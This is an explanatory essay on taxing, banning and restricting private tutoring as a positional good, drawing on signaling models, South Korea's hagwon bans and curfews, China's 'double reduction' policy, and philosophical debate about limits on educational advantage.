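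Economists have written little about taxing signals. Bastani, Blumkin and Micheletto (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution and Education Signaling*, knew of only one earlier paper in their field that discussed it explicitly. They consider a government that wants to make the worst-off workers as well off as possible. The government can see how many years people study, but only employers can see the quality of their education, as shown by grades or a college's reputation.

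In this model the government may want to prevent employers from telling workers apart, because then everyone earns the average wage. An income tax alone cannot achieve this, because able workers could still distinguish themselves with a shorter but more demanding education. The government therefore also sets a minimum amount of schooling or subsidises years of study at a rate that depends on income, which is almost the opposite of taxing education. Bastani, Blumkin and Micheletto (2021), in *Optimal Redistribution in the Presence of Signaling*, had found that if education has only one dimension, and the government can tax it directly, the best policy always lets employers distinguish the two types of worker. Whether a government should tax or subsidise schooling therefore depends on how much it wants to redistribute and on what employers can see that the tax office cannot.

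### What a tax misses

A tax office can track payments to tutors but not how much pupils study on their own. If a tax made every family give up its tutor, pupils would put just as much into studying alone, and the government would collect no revenue to refund. This matters for the tax of about 22 per cent that Kim and colleagues proposed for South Korea, which would apply to private education but not to a pupil's own study.

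A tax on tutoring academies would fall on childcare as well as on competition for school places. The Korea Times (2026) reports that South Korea's statistics service attributes part of the rise in private education to academies looking after children while both parents work.

Charging for school places can also exclude able children from poor families. Suppose the selective school with places for half its applicants charges 0.5 for a place worth 1, and shares the money among everyone who applied. The cut-off score falls from 0.5 to 0.25, effort halves, and every applicant gains except the most able, who breaks even. This assumes that 0.5 is the same sacrifice for every family. If money matters twice as much to a poor family, the fee alone costs that family as much as the place is worth, so its child will not compete, however able she is.

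A tax on education creates a similar difficulty in the job market, because students pay it years before they earn the higher wage. The tax excludes students who cannot borrow, even when their education would pay off. Collecting the money later, from graduates who earn more, would avoid this.

### South Korea's bans and curfews

Governments have usually restricted tutoring instead of taxing it, and South Korea has been trying to do so for longer than most. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* reports that the country abolished entrance exams for middle schools in 1969, and in 1974 began to allocate high school places in Seoul and Busan by lottery within each area. The aim was to stop children cramming, but families kept paying for lessons. Some may also have moved to larger cities because the new system tied a pupil's school to the neighbourhood.

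In 1980 South Korea's government banned all private tutoring. Parents hired tutors illegally, and the tutors charged extra for the risk, which made lessons harder for poorer families to afford. Later governments relaxed the ban, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2000. By then the country had 14,043 hagwons (private cram schools), up from 381 in 1980.

Curfews are a milder restriction. A 2006 law gave local education offices more power to set closing times for hagwons, and by 2009 every office had set one. Hagwon owners, supported by some parents and pupils, argued that the curfews violated children's right to education, but the court upheld them. The government offered rewards to people who reported hagwons that stayed open late. In 2011 Daegu, Gwangju and Gyeonggi province followed Seoul in moving the closing time for high school pupils from midnight to 10 p.m.

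*Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* uses survey data on 190,276 middle and high school pupils from 2009 to 2012 to compare places that tightened their curfew on hagwons (private tutoring academies) with places that did not. Earlier closing did not significantly reduce the money or hours families spent on tutoring. High school pupils turned to other kinds of lessons, and the main alternatives, one-to-one and small-group tuition, cost more than a hagwon. The result for middle school pupils is less reliable because their spending was already following different trends in the two groups of places. An earlier version of the paper, by Choi and Choi de Mendizábal, was titled *When one door closes*.

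Cho and Choi also found no fall in high school pupils' total tutoring hours or their families' spending over the same period, but pupils slept more and spent more time online for fun. Pupils of the highest social status did not change how they used their time, perhaps because their families could bring a tutor to the house. If lessons moved to earlier in the day, the curfew did nothing to end the arms race, but it let many teenagers go to bed earlier, which may be a worthwhile benefit.

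Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that the richest families spent less on tutoring after a 10 p.m. curfew. The findings may be compatible. If those families account for a quarter of spending, a 10 per cent cut would lower the total by only 2.5 per cent, which a study of average spending could easily miss. Kim and colleagues also used data up to 2015. But it is harder to explain why rich families would spend less while the highest-status pupils kept the same timetable. The evidence on how curfews affect different income groups is therefore weak.

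Other measures changed which lessons families bought. When the public education channel broadcast free classes and the university entrance exam began to draw on them, hagwons that taught the broadcast material became popular. When universities gave more weight to essays and activities, tutors offered help with those. State-supported after-school classes gave poorer pupils more teaching, but in 2009–12, half of middle and high school pupils from households earning over 4 million won a month took both these classes and private lessons.

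The latest restriction, in force since October 2026, bars private academies from setting placement tests for preschoolers, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't bans private academies' placement tests for young children* (2026). This removes one exam that parents had a reason to prepare their children for. But *Preschool test ban forces South Korea's English hagwons to rethink placement* (Sand, 2026) points out that English academies will still have to deal with large differences in ability among enrolled children. A popular academy with more applicants than places will also need another way to choose, and charging a higher price is an obvious one.

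### China's "double reduction"

China went further in July 2021 with its "double reduction" policy, which aimed to cut homework and tutoring during the nine years of compulsory school. Companies that taught school subjects to these pupils had to become non-profit organisations and could not teach at weekends or in school holidays. Local authorities stopped licensing new companies.

The policy left in place the exam that decides which pupils go on to an academic high school, so families still had a reason to pay for preparation. By September 2021 the education ministry was telling officials to look for illegal teaching by live-in tutors and people hired as domestic staff. As in South Korea after 1980, such a ban favours families who can afford their own tutor. The closure of tutoring companies is therefore poor evidence that families, particularly rich ones, spent less.

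### Should families be free to buy an advantage?

Even a restriction that worked would need a justification, since it stops parents from paying for their children's education. Halliday (2016), in *Private education, positional goods, and the arms race problem*, argues that markets in private education upset a balance between two purposes of education, helping children develop and screening people for later opportunities. Because education is partly a positional good, companies both respond to parents' wish to put their children ahead and encourage it.

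Halliday treats the arms race as a collective action problem, which a market in lessons makes worse by allowing many more families to seek an advantage over others. He also argues that such a market tends to become exploitative, because a company can profit from selling lessons to people who would all be better off if none of them had bought any.

In 2006 the philosophers Brighouse and Swift used the positional value of education to defend limits on educational inequality. They were answering the levelling-down objection, which says that making some people worse off cannot be an improvement if nobody becomes better off. The objection is persuasive for a good such as eyesight, since blinding one person does not help another to see. But if jobs go to people with better qualifications than their rivals, reducing the schooling of the richest children improves the prospects of the others. So someone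 who cares only about how well off the poor are, and not about equality itself, still has a reason to limit what the rich can buy.

Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, accepts that aim and argues that such a limit would defeat it. Parents who want their child to get ahead will spend the money they save on tutoring or a house near a better school, rather than give it to the local state school, where other pupils would share the benefit. If the government stops the tutoring too, they will pay for some other advantage, such as cello lessons.

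Limiting one credential makes others, such as playing the cello, more valuable because employers and colleges will give them more weight. Rich families can pay for those as well. Freiman compares employers and colleges to a coach who chooses athletes by their sprint and their jump. If everyone runs equally fast, only the jump affects the coach's choice. Even having been read bedtime stories as a child could decide who gets a job if two candidates were otherwise equal.

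This goes too far. If the coach can learn little from the jump about who will be good, he may choose almost at random, which improves a poor athlete's chances. Rich parents may also gain less of an advantage by spending money on music than on an expensive school. But the Korean studies found that families switched to other lessons, and Chetty and colleagues found that American colleges reward extracurricular activities.

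Freiman finally argues that the new competition would be worse than the old one. He says expensive schools teach children things that make them more productive than cello lessons would, and that this eventually benefits others through cheaper goods, better jobs and higher tax revenue. If equalising education lowered economic growth from 3 to 2.75 per cent a year, a worker starting on $25,000 would lose almost $200,000 over a 50-year career, or about 7 per cent of her earnings. Freiman says the quarter-point drop is only an illustration.

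That guess is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on expensive schooling being productive. If the extra schooling mainly signals ability to employers, or teaches exam technique, losing it would hardly affect growth. The Brazilian evidence that preparation can build useful skills supports Freiman, but the small gains in learning at Boston's exam schools do not. The argument is also about limits on spending. A refunded tax would cause some of the same substitution, but families who kept buying lessons would be paying for benefits to everyone else.

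Much of this dispute is about facts. Suppose a poor child has a 10 per cent chance of a job paying 100,000 and will otherwise earn 30,000, so her expected pay is 37,000. A cap on educational spending raises her chance to 15 per cent and her expected pay to 40,500. If slower growth then takes 7 per cent off all pay, she can expect about 37,700, which is still slightly more than without the cap. But if rich families find other ways to stay ahead and her chance remains 10 per cent, she can expect only 34,400. The loss from slower growth also increases over time. On Freiman's figures it is about 11 per cent for a child born today. Even if the cap raised her chance to 15 per cent, she could then expect about 36,000, which is less than without the cap.

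Brighouse and Swift could not easily defend the cap in cases where the worse-off person loses, because they too put the interests of the worse off ahead of equality. Someone who thinks a fair chance at the best jobs matters more than income could defend it. No estimate of growth or tutoring would settle that disagreement, or settle which advantages parents may give their children. Brighouse and Swift object to parents choosing an expensive school to help their child win the best jobs, but they accept bedtime stories, which may also help the child, because reading together is part of a good relationship between parent and child.
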